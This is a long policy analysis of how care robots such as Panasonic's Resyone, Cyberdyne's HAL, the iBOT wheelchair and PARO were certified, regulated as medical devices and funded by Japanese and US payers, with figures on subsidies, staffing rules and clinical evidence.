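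Even after more than four years inside the project, Panasonic's engineers found the requirements vague. *Design and Evaluation of Rise Assisting Bed "Resyone®" based on ISO 13482* (Kume, Tsukada and Kawakami, 2015) calls ISO 13482 a "conceptual standard" without concrete values, and the functional safety standard behind it "difficult to interpret". The engineers published their case as an example for others. A smaller firm starting from the published text would presumably have found the process much harder.

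Cost made this worse. At the 2014 evaluation, Hirukawa said that makers had cried out when they heard about SIL 3, one of the higher grades on another scale of reliability for safety functions. Companies hoped to sell care equipment for 50,000 or 100,000 yen, and nobody would buy a 20-million-yen version. Noboru Sugimoto, a panel member who had co-written the Wakamaru paper, thought the project had the wrong goal. He argued that a robot holding a person up should above all keep working, since one that shuts down at every fault may drop the person. He thought designing for few breakdowns would also be cheaper.

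### Why Resyone Plus needed a second certificate

Several changes in the 2017 model affected safety, though they look modest from the outside. The wheelchair could now go on either side of the bed, which created new positions where a hand might get caught or the frame might tip. Panasonic also changed the timing of the backrest and leg rest movements to reduce sliding and pressure on the body. An assessor who had tested the old bed couldn't assume that the changed parts were safe.

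The safety controls also changed, though less visibly. In *離床アシストロボット“リショーネPlus”の安全技術開発* (2018), Kume, Tsukada and Kawakami explain that functional safety takes a lot of time, and that care robots sell in small numbers to buyers who want a low price. They developed Resyone Plus around a form of functional safety meant to suit cheap, low-volume products. This new safety argument needed a new assessment.

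Safety work is expensive per unit largely because production runs are small. If, for illustration, the safety work on a model cost 50 million yen, it would add 5,000 yen per bed over a run of 10,000 beds, but 250,000 yen per bed over a run of 200. The larger figure is more than a quarter of the 900,000 yen that Panasonic charged for Resyone Plus. A redesign that needs new safety work adds further cost, so the rule also discourages small improvements.

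One way to reduce the cost is to certify a part that several machines can share. Hiroshi Gonaikawa, another member of the 2014 panel, had urged the project to assess modules as well as finished robots. Panasonic later took a similar approach, announcing in *Safety Control Systems Designed for Robotic Mobility Obtains International Standard Certification* (2019) that JQA had certified a safety control system for personal mobility robots in September 2019. The certification was under IEC 62061, a functional safety standard for machinery. A maker that uses a certified controller still has to assess the whole robot but can skip some of the slowest work.

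### Cyberdyne's HAL: on the market first, certified later

HAL is a powered frame worn on the legs. It detects faint electrical signals from the wearer's muscles through electrodes on the skin and uses them to drive motors at the hips and knees. Cyberdyne, which grew out of the University of Tsukuba, began renting out the welfare version in 2008 without a safety certificate. At the time, no safety standard for such a machine existed and no outside body could assess it.

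Cyberdyne was unsure how safe its wearable robot suit, HAL, needed to be. Factory robots are usually kept away from people, but HAL has to be strapped to them. According to NEDO's *安全技術を導入した人間装着型生活支援ロボットスーツ HAL の開発*, the company at first used the risk management standard for medical devices. It then developed its own method, which traced how each hazard could lead to a hazardous situation and then to harm. For example, a failed sensor (the hazard) could make the suit push a knee at the wrong moment (the hazardous situation), and the wearer might fall (the harm). The engineers estimated how often each hazard arose and how likely it was to lead to the next step. They then combined the frequency of the harm with its severity to assign one of four risk levels, the top two of which were unacceptable.

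They avoided multiplying or adding scores because the numbers would have been arbitrary, and a hazard that could kill might never have reached an acceptable total, however rare the engineers made it. By the time of certification, the tables listed about 170 hazards that led to only 16 hazardous situations, so one measure could often block many hazards.

As with Wakamaru, HAL's safety came partly from weak motors, whose maximum output was below the wearer's own maximum strength. But wearers rely on HAL while standing and walking, so Cyberdyne, unlike Mitsubishi, couldn't treat the electronics as irrelevant to safety. Several circuit boards monitored one another and could cut the power.

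No standard durability test existed for such a suit, so the engineers devised one. They strapped HAL to a dummy, lifted it 20 millimetres and dropped it 30,977 times. Each landing put a load of about 1.8 times the combined weight of the dummy and suit on each leg. Nothing broke, and no screws came loose. At 5,000 steps a day with each foot, the test equalled only about six days of walking. The standard for artificial legs calls for 3 million load cycles, which would have been excessive for HAL because its wearers used it in training sessions and carried part of the load themselves. But 30,977 drops are weak evidence of durability for a machine that may stay in service for years.

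JQA certified HAL on 27 February 2013 against the draft standard that ISO had released in 2011. In November 2014, two smaller HAL models that support the lower back, one for carers and one for other workers, received certificates under the final standard (CYBERDYNE, 2014). A medical version of HAL followed a different legal route.

By the end of the project, more than 160 Japanese facilities were using 400 of the leg suits. The certificate probably accounts for little of this use, since Cyberdyne had been renting out the suits for about five years before receiving it.

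### Honda's walking aid and the question of falls

Honda's device is much simpler. It weighs 2.6 kilograms, sits around the hips, and gives each leg a small push in time with the wearer's stride. Honda had designed it for rehabilitation, with a therapist at the patient's side. For the project, the company considered exercise classes in which one trainer looked after five or six older people. Nobody would be close enough to catch someone who stumbled, so Honda's engineers asked whether the device would make a fall more harmful and whether a fault in it could cause one.

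To test how the device affected the impact of a fall, the engineers dropped a crash-test dummy the size of a small woman, with and without the device. Without it, the dummy hit the floor with a force of at least 4.2 kilonewtons, the average force that breaks an older person's hip. The device greatly reduced the impact on the hips as a whole, but the engineers worried that its motors, which sit over the top of the thigh bone, might concentrate the force there. They then used a second rig to drop a weight onto a model of the hip, and found that the device also reduced the load on the bone.

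For the second question, they deliberately made the device malfunction while people walked in it under protected conditions. It stopped helping, pushed too hard, pushed at the wrong time or locked a joint. Nobody fell or badly lost their balance.

Trials in real settings followed. Older people used the device 2,977 times in 55 exercise classes, and it was used another 1,137 times in care facilities. It caused no falls or injuries. Cyberdyne had earlier reported that 64 patients completed 16 sessions each with HAL without harm, though therapists or a harness supported those at risk of falling.

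A clean record like this puts a limit on the risk but doesn't prove that it is zero. A common rule of thumb is that, after n uses without an accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n:

| Device | Uses without a machine-related injury | Plausible upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | 1,024 | about 1 in 340 |
| Honda's walking aid | 4,114 | about 1 in 1,370 |

The real limits are somewhat looser because the same people used the devices many times. An exercise programme with 100 participants who each attend twice a week would exceed 4,114 uses in about five months. These trials were large enough to reveal a common problem but could easily have missed a rare and serious one.

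NEDO recorded that Honda's walking aid met the ISO 13482 requirements that applied to it, but Honda received none of the three certificates that JQA issued during the project. Those went to HAL, Resyone and, last, a warehouse safety system from the logistics firm Daifuku. Honda launched the walking aid in July 2015, according to Cabinet Office slides.

### Did certificates sell robots?

A panel of seven outside experts scored the project in 2014, on a scale from 0 to 3. NEDO's *事後評価報告書（案）概要* (2014) gives the averages:

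| Criterion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Need for the project | 3.0 |
| Management | 2.1 |
| Results | 2.3 |
| Commercial prospects and plans | 1.9 |

All seven panel members gave top marks for need, but only one gave top marks for commercial prospects. The panel praised the standard and the certificates, but warned that proving a robot safe doesn't by itself lead people to adopt it, and asked for other ways to support the industry. It also wanted more examples of certification helping a business, and said NEDO should have planned in advance how to track this.

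The panel's praise should be discounted somewhat, because its chair, Masao Mukaidono, had also led the selection of the project's participants and sat on its mid-term review. His involvement makes the doubts about sales more convincing, since he had little reason to exaggerate them.

Takeo Omichi, his deputy, recalled that people had long blamed poor sales of robots on the lack of proven safety. The certificates were a rough test of this explanation, because if it were right, certified robots should have started to sell much better and many more makers should have applied. By late 2015 the Cabinet Office counted six certificates. One of the newest was for RT.Works' powered walker, which JQA certified as a mobile servant that July, according to JARI's *ISO 13482に基づく移動型ロボットの認証* (2015). AIST later counted seven certified robots and said that four companies had begun selling theirs. Resyone Plus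 followed in 2017. A more recent total is hard to find, and it is unclear whether Panasonic still sells Resyone Plus.

The project cost 7.4 billion yen and led to seven certified robots, or roughly a billion yen each. Most of the money went into tests, a building and a standard that later makers could also use, so the cost per robot is an unfair measure of the project. But the project would look much better if many later makers had used them.

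This slow start may have been due to weak demand for care robots, which would have given few companies a reason to certify one, or certification may have remained too difficult for newcomers. There is good evidence of the difficulty. In September 2018, more than four years after the standard came out, AIST (2018) and its partners wrote that developers of care robots still had to work by trial and error, because no document brought together how to design and test them for safety. The guideline project for inexperienced makers began only in 2021. The evidence on demand is weaker, but Wakamaru suggests that certification was not the only obstacle, since the robot had an easy route to a certificate and most families still didn't want it.

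## What happens when a care robot counts as a medical device?

Whether a robot counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker claims it is for. Motorised leg braces are a consumer product if they are sold for hill walking. They may be a personal care robot under ISO 13482 if they are sold to care homes so that residents can keep up on outings. If the maker claims they improve walking after a stroke, they are a medical device, so ISO 13482 no longer applies and the maker needs evidence about patients as well as the hardware.

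The maker doesn't decide alone whether its robot is a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also considers advertising and other signs of what the company intends. It told Ekso, an American exoskeleton maker, to file for clearance before marketing its device, according to RAPS (2015), a society for regulatory specialists. The boundary also differs between countries. The United States and the European Union regulate powered wheelchairs as medical devices, while Japan treats them as welfare equipment.

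### What evidence each class requires

Medical-device laws sort products into classes by risk. In the United States, class I devices often need no review before sale, as Gaffney (2014) explains in *FDA Loosens Regulatory Controls on Stair-Climbing Wheelchairs*. For most class II devices, the maker files a "510(k)" submission arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A class III device needs premarket approval, so the maker must prove with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. New devices fall into class III unless the regulator reclassifies them or finds them equivalent to an existing device, according to FDA's *Physical Medicine Devices; Reclassification of Stair-Climbing Wheelchairs* (2014).

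| | Lowest risk | Middle | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Class I: basic rules, often no review before sale | Class II: tests set for that type of device, usually with a 510(k) | Class III: premarket approval, normally with a clinical trial |
| European Union | Class I: the maker's own declaration, backed by a technical file and a clinical evaluation | Classes IIa and IIb: similar evidence, checked by an outside "notified body" | Class III: closer review by a notified body, normally with a clinical trial |
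| Japan | Class I: notification to the authorities | Class II: certification by a private body if an official standard exists, otherwise government approval | Classes III and IV: mostly government approval |

The class numbers don't match across the three systems. An ordinary powered wheelchair is class II in the United States but class I in the European Union, where the manufacturer can declare conformity itself.

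In Europe, a robot's medical device class can also affect which AI rules apply to it. The EU's AI Act has a list of high-risk uses, but it also treats AI as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that needs a notified body's review. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch overlooked this second rule when they complained that the list in the 2021 proposal left out healthcare. The rule does not cover a companion robot with no medical claim, even if it talks to the same patients all day.

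### iBOT: approval in a year

The iBOT is a powered wheelchair that climbs stairs. Its wheels sit in pairs, and each pair can rotate so that one wheel passes over the other onto the next step. Gyroscopes and computers keep the chair from tipping forwards or backwards, while the user leans to set the direction and holds the handrail. The chair can also balance on two wheels, which raises the user to the eye level of someone standing. The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson began developing the iBOT with the inventor Dean Kamen's firm, DEKA, in 1995, according to the trade magazine Mobility Management.

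In 1979, an FDA advisory panel called stair-climbing wheelchairs experimental and said nobody had data to support their safe use. The agency put them in class III, the strictest class, in 1983 and began to require premarket approval in 2000, according to a later proposal in the Federal Register (2013). Before then, a petitioner had asked the FDA to move them to class II, but didn't supply the extra evidence it wanted.

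Independence Technology, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, applied for premarket approval on 31 July 2002 and received it on 13 August 2003, under expedited review. The FDA's database entry, *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2003), lists both dates.

In the main clinical study, only 20 people tried the iBOT and their own mobility device on a driving test of 15 tasks. They managed more independently in the iBOT. Three people fell, and the study attributed all three falls to the user's judgment, according to the official safety summary reproduced in Innolitics' *INDEPENDENCE (TM) IBOT 3000/4000 MOBILITY SYSTEM*. Blaming the user is a weak defence, because the iBOT relies on its user to lean correctly on stairs. *J&J Independence iBOT Stair-Climbing Data Need Scrutiny, FDA Panel Says* (2002) reports that the FDA's outside advisers had asked for an evaluation of stair-climbing training.

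The FDA allowed sales of the iBOT wheelchair only on prescription and only to people who completed training. The label ruled out anyone who weighed more than 250 pounds, had recently had a seizure, had severe osteoporosis, or needed a ventilator or a reclining seat. These limits excluded many of the frailest wheelchair users. In March 2005, the FDA approved an improved model, the iBOT 4000, based on bench tests alone.

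### Medicare pays for the ordinary part

Medicare is the US public health insurance scheme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. CMS, the agency that runs it, opened a review of the iBOT in January 2006 at the maker's request. CMS's *INDEPENDENCE iBOT 4000 Mobility System* (2006) states that FDA approval alone doesn't entitle a device to coverage. The equipment must also be durable, serve mainly a medical purpose, be of little use to healthy people and be suitable for use at home.

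CMS assessed each of the iBOT's functions separately. Medicare would cover the standard mode, which does not use the gyroscopes, because it works like any powered wheelchair. In its draft decision that April, CMS compared the stair function with a stairlift, which it already classed as a convenience. It reasoned that healthy people also want to reach high shelves and talk at eye level, and that four-wheel drive was mostly for outdoors.

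CMS received 146 comments in the first round, and 97% supported coverage. An association of rehabilitation doctors warned that a refusal would discourage inventors. But CMS wanted evidence that the special functions helped people to wash, dress, eat or use the toilet at home, and the 20-person study hadn't measured that. The study had found the iBOT harder to manoeuvre indoors than outdoors, and harder than other mobility equipment. The final decision, on 27 July 2006, covered only the standard mode.

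A national coverage decision doesn't set a price, and press reports differ on how much Medicare paid for the iBOT. WBUR's *iBOT's End Puts Power Wheelchair's Users In Tough Spot* (2011) reports a payment of about $5,000 toward a $25,000 chair, while the Daily Herald reports about $6,000 toward $22,000. Buyers therefore needed about $16,000 to $20,000 from other sources.

Independence Technology stopped selling the iBOT wheelchair in January 2009 and promised parts and service through 2013. Watanabe (2009) reports in *Independence Technology Discontinues the iBOT* that the company blamed weak demand and called the "challenging reimbursement environment" one factor. WBUR and the Daily Herald put sales at a few hundred a year, but the company told Watanabe that the total was "in the hundreds, not the thousands". New Mobility, a magazine for wheelchair users, reported 400 in all, which fits the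 company's account better. At the final list price of $26,100, 400 chairs would have brought in only about $10 million after more than a decade of development and marketing.

Safety problems don't seem to have ended production. One recall began in July 2004 and closed in February 2005 (FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2004)), nearly four years before the company ended production. A second recall began in 2010, after sales had stopped.

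### Easier rules and a second launch

DEKA petitioned the FDA in October 2012 to move stair-climbing wheelchairs to class II. By then it could cite its own test results, a record of real use and published wheelchair standards. Most of the 285 comments on the FDA's proposal supported the change but focused on payment and availability, which the agency couldn't consider. A coalition of patient and consumer groups argued in the National Center for Health Research's *Comments on Proposed Order on Reclassification of Stair-Climbing Wheelchairs* that the change would put vulnerable people at greater risk.

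The FDA made the change on 14 April 2014. Makers no longer had to seek premarket approval, but they still had to run fatigue, impact, braking, stability, battery and software tests, show that the chair could climb stairs safely, and prove in usability studies that patients could operate it after training. In 1979, the panel behind the original classification had said that nobody knew enough to write a performance standard for these machines. By 2014 the FDA knew enough, largely because a maker had built and sold one.

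The chair took another five years to return to the market. Toyota agreed in 2016 to help develop a new version, and the FDA (2018) cleared it for sale in a letter dated 2 March. Watanabe (2019), in *Mobius Mobility Plans iBOT Relaunch This Summer*, describes a new company, Mobius Mobility, that planned to sell the chair directly to users, who would file their own insurance claims.

Mobius began billing Medicare only in January 2024, according to Mobius Mobility's *What You Need to Know About Medicare & the iBOT® PMD* (2024). The 2006 rule, which names the old iBOT 4000, was still in effect in July 2026, and CMS gives no end date for it. Medicare treats the new chair similarly. In HME News' *Mobius Mobility increases access to iBOT*, the company's chief executive, Lucas Merrow, said that Medicare won't cover certain features, but that users can pay for them and the company will turn them on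 in software. Whether an otherwise nearly identical chair can climb stairs may therefore depend on whether its owner paid for that feature.

Open Minds' *CMS Expands Medicare Coverage Of Mobility Devices* reports that Medicare extended its coverage to powered seat elevation in May 2023, partly because it helps people get in and out of the chair. The version of the iBOT that the FDA (2025) cleared on 30 January 2025 added seat elevation to the standard mode, the part Medicare pays for. The timing suggests that the company made the change to fit Medicare's coverage, though it may have had other reasons.

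The FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) database lists nine adverse event reports for stair-climbing wheelchairs from 2021 to 2023. This is only somewhat reassuring, because nobody has published how many chairs were in use and users may not report every fall.

### Approval or payment?

Seeking approval delayed the iBOT and cost Johnson & Johnson money, which probably raised the chair's price somewhat. But the FDA's review took just over a year of an eight-year development, and the approved chair was then on the market for more than five years and hardly sold. The rules were easier after 2014, yet no new iBOT appeared until 2019 at the earliest. If premarket approval had been the main obstacle, removing it should have had a quicker effect.

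It is better to compare payers, because they were all deciding whether to pay for the same approved wheelchair, the iBOT. The US Department of Veterans Affairs bought some of the original iBOTs when Medicare would pay only for an ordinary wheelchair. The department now covers the full cost of the new iBOT for veterans who qualify, according to Mobius Mobility's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The experts New Mobility interviewed all blamed the original iBOT's failure on insurers' refusal to pay, and thought private insurers had followed Medicare.

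That's decent evidence that payment mattered more than approval, but other factors also limited the iBOT's use. Watanabe points out that the company bypassed the specialist suppliers who normally recommend wheelchairs. The chair also cost too much for the people able to use it, and it lacked the tilting and reclining seats that people with more severe disabilities needed. Even with full payment, it would have suited a fairly narrow group. The FDA had asked whether the iBOT did what its maker claimed without undue harm. CMS's objection to Medicare coverage was about whether climbing stairs served a medical purpose, not whether the chair was safe.

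### HAL: one suit, two kinds of claim

A company can develop both medical and non-medical versions of the same robot, as Cyberdyne did with its HAL suit. Cyberdyne makes no medical claim for the welfare version. The company took the medical version to Europe first and obtained certification for it there as a medical device in 2013.

Japan's health ministry approved the medical version of Cyberdyne's HAL suit in November 2015, after a randomised trial in people with slowly progressing nerve and muscle diseases. The approval covered eight such diseases, including some muscular dystrophies, and public health insurance began paying for the treatment in 2016. Most older people who are unsteady on their feet have none of these diseases, so the approval gave Cyberdyne access to health insurance money for far fewer people than its welfare suit could serve.

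The US FDA placed powered exoskeletons in class II in February 2015 (*Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton*, 2015). In December 2017 it cleared Cyberdyne's HAL suit for use with spinal cord injuries. By then Cyberdyne could compare HAL with exoskeletons already on sale, an option the iBOT's makers did not have in 2002.

### PARO and the wellness exemption

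The robot seal PARO is regulated in the United States as a biofeedback device, which puts it in class II. But US rules exempt battery-powered, prescription biofeedback devices for relaxation training from the 510(k) requirement, and PARO appears to have been sold under that exemption. If so, the FDA didn't have to examine any trial of PARO before it went on sale.

PARO is a robotic seal that costs about $6,000 and is the same device in the United States and Japan. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2019) attributes government support for it in both countries to its certification as a therapeutic medical device. This is doubtful for Japan, where PARO's developers have sold it as a companion. Japan also subsidises many care robots that are sold without medical claims.

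A newer companion robot can avoid medical review. Under its general wellness policy, the FDA doesn't apply its device requirements to a product that meets two conditions. The maker may claim only general benefits, such as relaxation or better sleep, or a well-established link between healthy habits and a chronic disease. The product must also pose little risk, which rules out implants, anything that pierces the skin, and technologies such as lasers that need specific controls. The FDA reissued the policy in January 2026, with changes that mostly concern wearable sensors. Congress wrote a similar exclusion into law in 2016, but only for software, so the exclusion of a robot's hardware still depends on a policy that the FDA could change.

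A furry robot marketed with the words "keeps you company and helps you unwind" would clearly not be regulated as a medical device, but it would be if its maker said that it reduces agitation in dementia. European law draws much the same distinction, based on whether the maker intends a medical purpose.

Critics can fairly call this evasion. The robot has the same effect on a confused resident however it is labelled, and care homes that read about trials of PARO will buy it for agitation anyway. The maker benefits from that research without having to run a trial or report bad outcomes to the device regulator. The robot also carries some risk. Hung and colleagues cite cases in which PARO made people angry or afraid, and one study in which depressive symptoms increased after the robot was taken away.

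The case for exempting robots sold without medical claims from medical-device rules is that regulation should match a product's risks and what its maker claims for it. Cats and radios don't need clinical trials, even though a cat can scratch. An exempt robot must still meet general product-safety law, and its maker cannot advertise it as a treatment and loses most of its chance of health insurance funding. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch report a concern that badly designed rules could keep useful robots from people, such as a feeding robot that could let someone eat in private.

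The exemption seems proportionate for a healthy adult who wants company, but it is much harder to defend for people with dementia, who can't weigh a vague claim against a price or easily tell anyone that the robot upsets them. The FDA's examples of risk are nearly all physical, and ISO 13482 has the same gap, so a robot can satisfy both without anyone checking what happens when a lonely person comes to depend on it. A narrower exemption could keep the light rules for the general public but require makers that sell to dementia wards to collect and report bad reactions, which would cost far less than the iBOT's premarket approval.

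## What did care payers and liability insurers want before they would cover a robot?

Care payers and liability insurers take on different costs when they cover a robot. A care payer spends money whenever someone gets the robot, so it wants evidence that the robot is useful. A liability insurer pays only when the robot hurts someone or damages something, so it needs to know how often that will happen and how much each claim will cost. Japan's care payer has published its demands in detail, but liability insurers rarely publish theirs.

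Under Japan's long-term care insurance, which began in 2000, local governments assess how much help each older person needs, and the national government sets the price of each service. A care home that buys a lifting robot therefore can't raise its prices to cover the cost. It has to recover the money through savings, a subsidy or an extra fee that the government allows.

### Subsidies for buying robots

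The government subsidises only certain kinds of equipment. Slides that the health ministry (MHLW) presented in June 2026 list 16 priority types, including transfer aids, walking aids, toilets, bathing equipment, bed sensors and communication robots. The list also includes software for keeping care records or managing residents' nutrition.

Since January 2025, the Techno-Aid Association, a Japanese foundation for assistive equipment, has kept a catalogue of products that may qualify. A panel of outside experts decides whether each product belongs in one of the 16 types. Listing is cheap, at ¥11,000 a year for the company and ¥6,600 for each product, with lower fees for renewal. The association re-examines a product if its safety or effectiveness comes into doubt. Prefectures can also approve products that aren't in the catalogue.

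Most conditions for a subsidy concern the care home. It must submit a plan for improving its work, get outside advice or training, and report the results. It also needs a committee that considers residents' safety, quality of care and staff workload. The conditions do not include an ISO 13482 certificate.

Chiba Prefecture published worked examples of its subsidy for fiscal 2024. In one, a nursing home with 50 places buys 20 mobility aids at ¥600,000 each. The prefecture pays three-quarters of the price, up to ¥300,000 per device:

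- Three-quarters of the price: ¥600,000 × 3/4 = ¥450,000
- Subsidy per device after the cap: ¥300,000
- Total subsidy: 20 × ¥300,000 = ¥6 million

The aids cost ¥12 million, so the home pays the other ¥6 million. The claim is also within two other limits, one device for every two places and ¥7.4 million in total. Under the previous year's rules, the same home could have claimed for only ten devices.

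The cap per device is higher for transfer and bathing aids, at ¥1 million, and the ministry's slides give the same two caps for fiscal 2026. Their effect depends heavily on the price. The last two rows of this table are illustrations, one of which uses the 2017 price of Panasonic's Resyone Plus bed:

| Device | Price | Subsidy | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensor | ¥200,000 | ¥150,000 | 75% |
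| Mobility aid | ¥600,000 | ¥300,000 | 50% |
| Transfer aid at the price of Resyone Plus | ¥900,000 | ¥675,000 | 75% |
| More elaborate transfer robot | ¥3,000,000 | ¥1,000,000 | 33% |

These caps also affect who pays for safety work. Suppose extra testing raises the price of a walking aid from ¥400,000 to ¥500,000. The subsidy stays at ¥300,000, so the home's share doubles from ¥100,000 to ¥200,000. But if testing raises the price of a ¥200,000 sensor, the prefecture pays three-quarters of the increase. This gives makers of expensive machines, which may need safety work the most, more reason to avoid it when it is costly.

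The national government has also favoured sensors directly. A separate ¥22 billion programme in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget concentrates on monitoring devices, record-keeping software and headsets for staff to talk to each other. Public money covers four-fifths of the cost. The ministry chose these three because it had confirmed they save working time, not because they are safer than lifting robots.

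### Did the subsidies lead homes to buy robots?

In MHLW's survey for fiscal 2018, 64% of care homes with monitoring devices said that financial help was one reason for getting them. Public money had helped pay for 48% of the robots in the survey, and for 76% of the wearable transfer aids. But the ministry had deliberately included homes from an earlier subsidy programme, so these figures probably overstate the role of subsidies nationally.

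*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Subsidies then typically covered half the price of a robot, but no more than ¥100,000. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots and others none, so the researchers could compare similar homes with different access to subsidies.

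They found that adoption was about 4 percentage points higher for every additional 10 subsidised robots a prefecture planned per 100 homes. The average plan was 21 robots per 100 homes, which corresponds to about 9 percentage points. Since 26% of homes had a robot, a rough extrapolation attributes about a third of adoption to the subsidies. This is good evidence that price mattered, because a fairly small discount had a large effect without any change in the safety rules.

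The researchers also examined whether robots replaced staff. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, since well-managed homes might both buy robots and recruit more easily. The researchers therefore used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise as an "instrumental variable", meaning something that affects whether a home gets a robot but shouldn't otherwise affect its staffing. If homes in prefectures that planned to subsidise more robots also have more staff, the robots are a likely reason.

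By this method, adopting robots led to about 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. The whole increase was among "non-regular" staff, who are often part-time or on temporary contracts. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, and there was no clear change in regular staff. Homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to say keeping staff was a problem.

These effects look too large. Most of the robots were monitoring devices, and a few bed sensors seem unlikely to make a home double its non-regular care workers. Only about a third of homes had trouble keeping staff, so a fall of 26 percentage points would nearly eliminate the problem. In the simple comparison, robots were associated with only about 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses. Generous prefectures may have helped their nursing homes in other ways, although the researchers checked for differences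 in local labour markets and controlled for other recruitment subsidies.

The survey also counted workers rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-time workers would appear to have added staff. Eggleston and her co-authors acknowledge that total staffing per resident may have risen or fallen. Their results make large job losses in 2017 unlikely but don't show that robots let a home provide the same care with fewer hours of work.

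*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a related study by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed homes over several years and also found that robots were associated with higher employment and better retention. Residents in homes with robots had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. However, homes with mobility robots had more falls, which a payer that looked only at staffing would miss.

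### Fewer staff in exchange for sensors

A subsidy pays for a device once, but staff are a continuing cost, so Japan also changed its staffing rules for care homes that use technology.

Before 2018, nursing homes could claim an extra fee if they had at least one more worker at night than the legal minimum. The first step, in 2018, let them claim it with 0.9 extra workers, averaged over time, if they used sensors for at least 15% of residents and had a committee to oversee the sensors' safe use. In MHLW's survey later that year, only 5.8% of the 583 homes that had sensors and were of an eligible type had registered for the fee on this basis. Saving one-tenth of a night worker may not have been worth the trouble.

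The survey also showed why the ministry might be cautious. Of 1,262 homes with robots, 26% had had an accident or near miss involving one. Among those homes, 36% reported mistakes by staff and 30% reported malfunctions. Another 19% reported incidents caused by people trusting the device too much, and 13% had problems with Wi-Fi or other radio signals. Most of these causes lie partly outside the machine, so testing the device before sale would not prevent all such incidents.

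A larger change came in 2024 for assisted-living homes that provide care under the insurance scheme. These homes normally need one care worker or nurse for every three residents who require care, but those with enough technology and a better division of work may now have 0.9 for every three. A home with 90 such residents would then need the equivalent of 27 full-time staff instead of 30.

Before the change, the ministry ran trials to measure how much time technology saved. Across 38 facilities, monitoring sensors saved each night worker an average of 17 minutes of direct care and walking around. In nine facilities, record-keeping software saved about 6 minutes per worker per shift.

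These savings alone don't justify a 10% cut in staff, which is equivalent to 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A worker who got both benefits in the same shift would save only 23 minutes. The ministry expects larger savings from combining several technologies and reassigning tasks, such as giving cleaning and bed-making to assistants. In the homes that go furthest with these changes, it aims for a 25% reduction in total working time, in line with its 2022 trials.

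An assisted-living home must also run its own trial before it reduces its staff. For at least three months it uses the technology and the new division of work but keeps to the normal staffing rule. A committee that includes people who provide the care then checks the data on safety, quality and workload, and the home submits the data to the local authority. It also has to meet five safety conditions:

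- Staff get enough rest, and their working conditions take account of the change.
- The home can call in extra people in an emergency, mainly staff who live nearby.
- Staff regularly check the devices for faults, with help from the makers.
- Staff receive the training they need.
- Residents who need visits to their rooms still get them.

Unlike a product certificate, this trial provides evidence from the actual building, residents and staff, so it can reveal a Wi-Fi dead spot or a carer who ignores alarms. However, three months in one home is too short to detect a small increase in rare accidents. The home also runs the trial and benefits financially from a good result.

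The relaxed rule probably affects few homes so far. The average assisted-living home has one care worker or nurse for every 2.6 residents, according to the ministry, or about 35 staff for 90 residents. That is well above even the old minimum of 30. Eggleston and her co-authors also found that nursing homes had more staff than the rules required. Staffing at most homes depends more on how many people they can recruit and the care they want to provide than on the legal minimum.

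### What a home must record

The 2024 reform also introduced two monthly fees, paid to homes that keep using technology to improve their work. The insurance scheme sets fees in units worth roughly ¥10 each. The lower fee is 10 units per resident per month and the higher is 100, so a home with 100 residents would receive about ¥120,000 or ¥1.2 million a year.

For the lower fee, a home needs at least one of three technologies: monitoring devices, communication tools such as headsets, or record-keeping software. It must hold a committee meeting every three months and report once a year on residents' quality of life and on staff working hours, overtime and paid leave taken. For the higher fee, it needs all three technologies, a better division of work, and data showing that the changes have helped. It must also measure the psychological strain on staff and record how they spend their time.

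In claims processed in May 2025, about 22% of services received the lower fee but only 2.5% received the higher one. The higher fee is ten times the lower, so its requirements must have discouraged many homes or been too hard for them to meet. Measuring staff time is a lot of work for a small home.

The annual report has no separate heading for accidents or near misses involving the devices, although the committee must consider safety. The government therefore regularly collects far more information on whether technology saves labour than on whether it hurts people. Adding a count of accidents and alarms that failed to sound would take little extra work, since the homes already send in a report.

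In 2026 the ministry is running more trials of the fees, the relaxed staffing rule, transfer and bathing aids, and AI tools for home visits and day care. Researchers will compare staff time, residents' abilities and staff wellbeing before and after the changes, and the results will inform the next fee revision.

### The test for equipment in private homes

An older person living at home usually rents equipment through the insurance scheme. MHLW prefers rental because people's needs change and equipment improves. The main exceptions are products that people wouldn't want to use after someone else, such as toilet seats, and products that wear out.

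To add a new type of equipment to the list, a maker must show that it meets seven requirements. MHLW's paper from March 2026 sets them out:

1. It helps the user to be more independent and also lightens the carer's work.
2. It has special value for care and is not an ordinary household product.
3. It is for daily life, not medical treatment.
4. People use it at home.
5. It supports basic actions such as getting up and moving around, and doesn't mainly replace a lost body part or function, as an artificial leg does.
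6. It is expensive enough that insurance coverage would encourage people to use it.
7. It needs no building work, so tenants can use it too.

Safety comes under the first requirement. The maker has to explain who shouldn't use the product, what could go wrong and how to clean and maintain it. In March 2026 the ministry proposed accepting documents from the product's launch as evidence that the device itself is safe. Makers would then have to focus on the risks that arise when a frail person and their family use it at home. This is sensible because it avoids repeating product tests and covers risks those tests often miss.

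One maker's request for coverage of a urination sensor shows how much the setting matters. The sensor uses ultrasound to estimate how full the bladder is and alerts the user or carer when it's time to go to the toilet. The maker supplied several small studies from hospitals and care homes. In one, the share of toilet use among 20 nursing-home residents rose by 23.7%, and in another, episodes of incontinence among nine hospital patients fell by 46.8%.

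MHLW's expert panel postponed a decision on the device in March 2021. Hospitals and care homes have staff day and night, but a family may be asleep or out when the alert comes. The maker's evidence from private homes was a web survey of 295 buyers. Only 51 answered, and 40 of them said the device helped. Buyers who had stopped using the device may have been less likely to reply. The panel wanted to know which users could wear it properly, how they should use it, and what support the maker would give families.

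The panel approved the sensor that November, and MHLW added it to the list of products people can buy with help from the insurance. So the demand for better evidence delayed coverage by about eight months.

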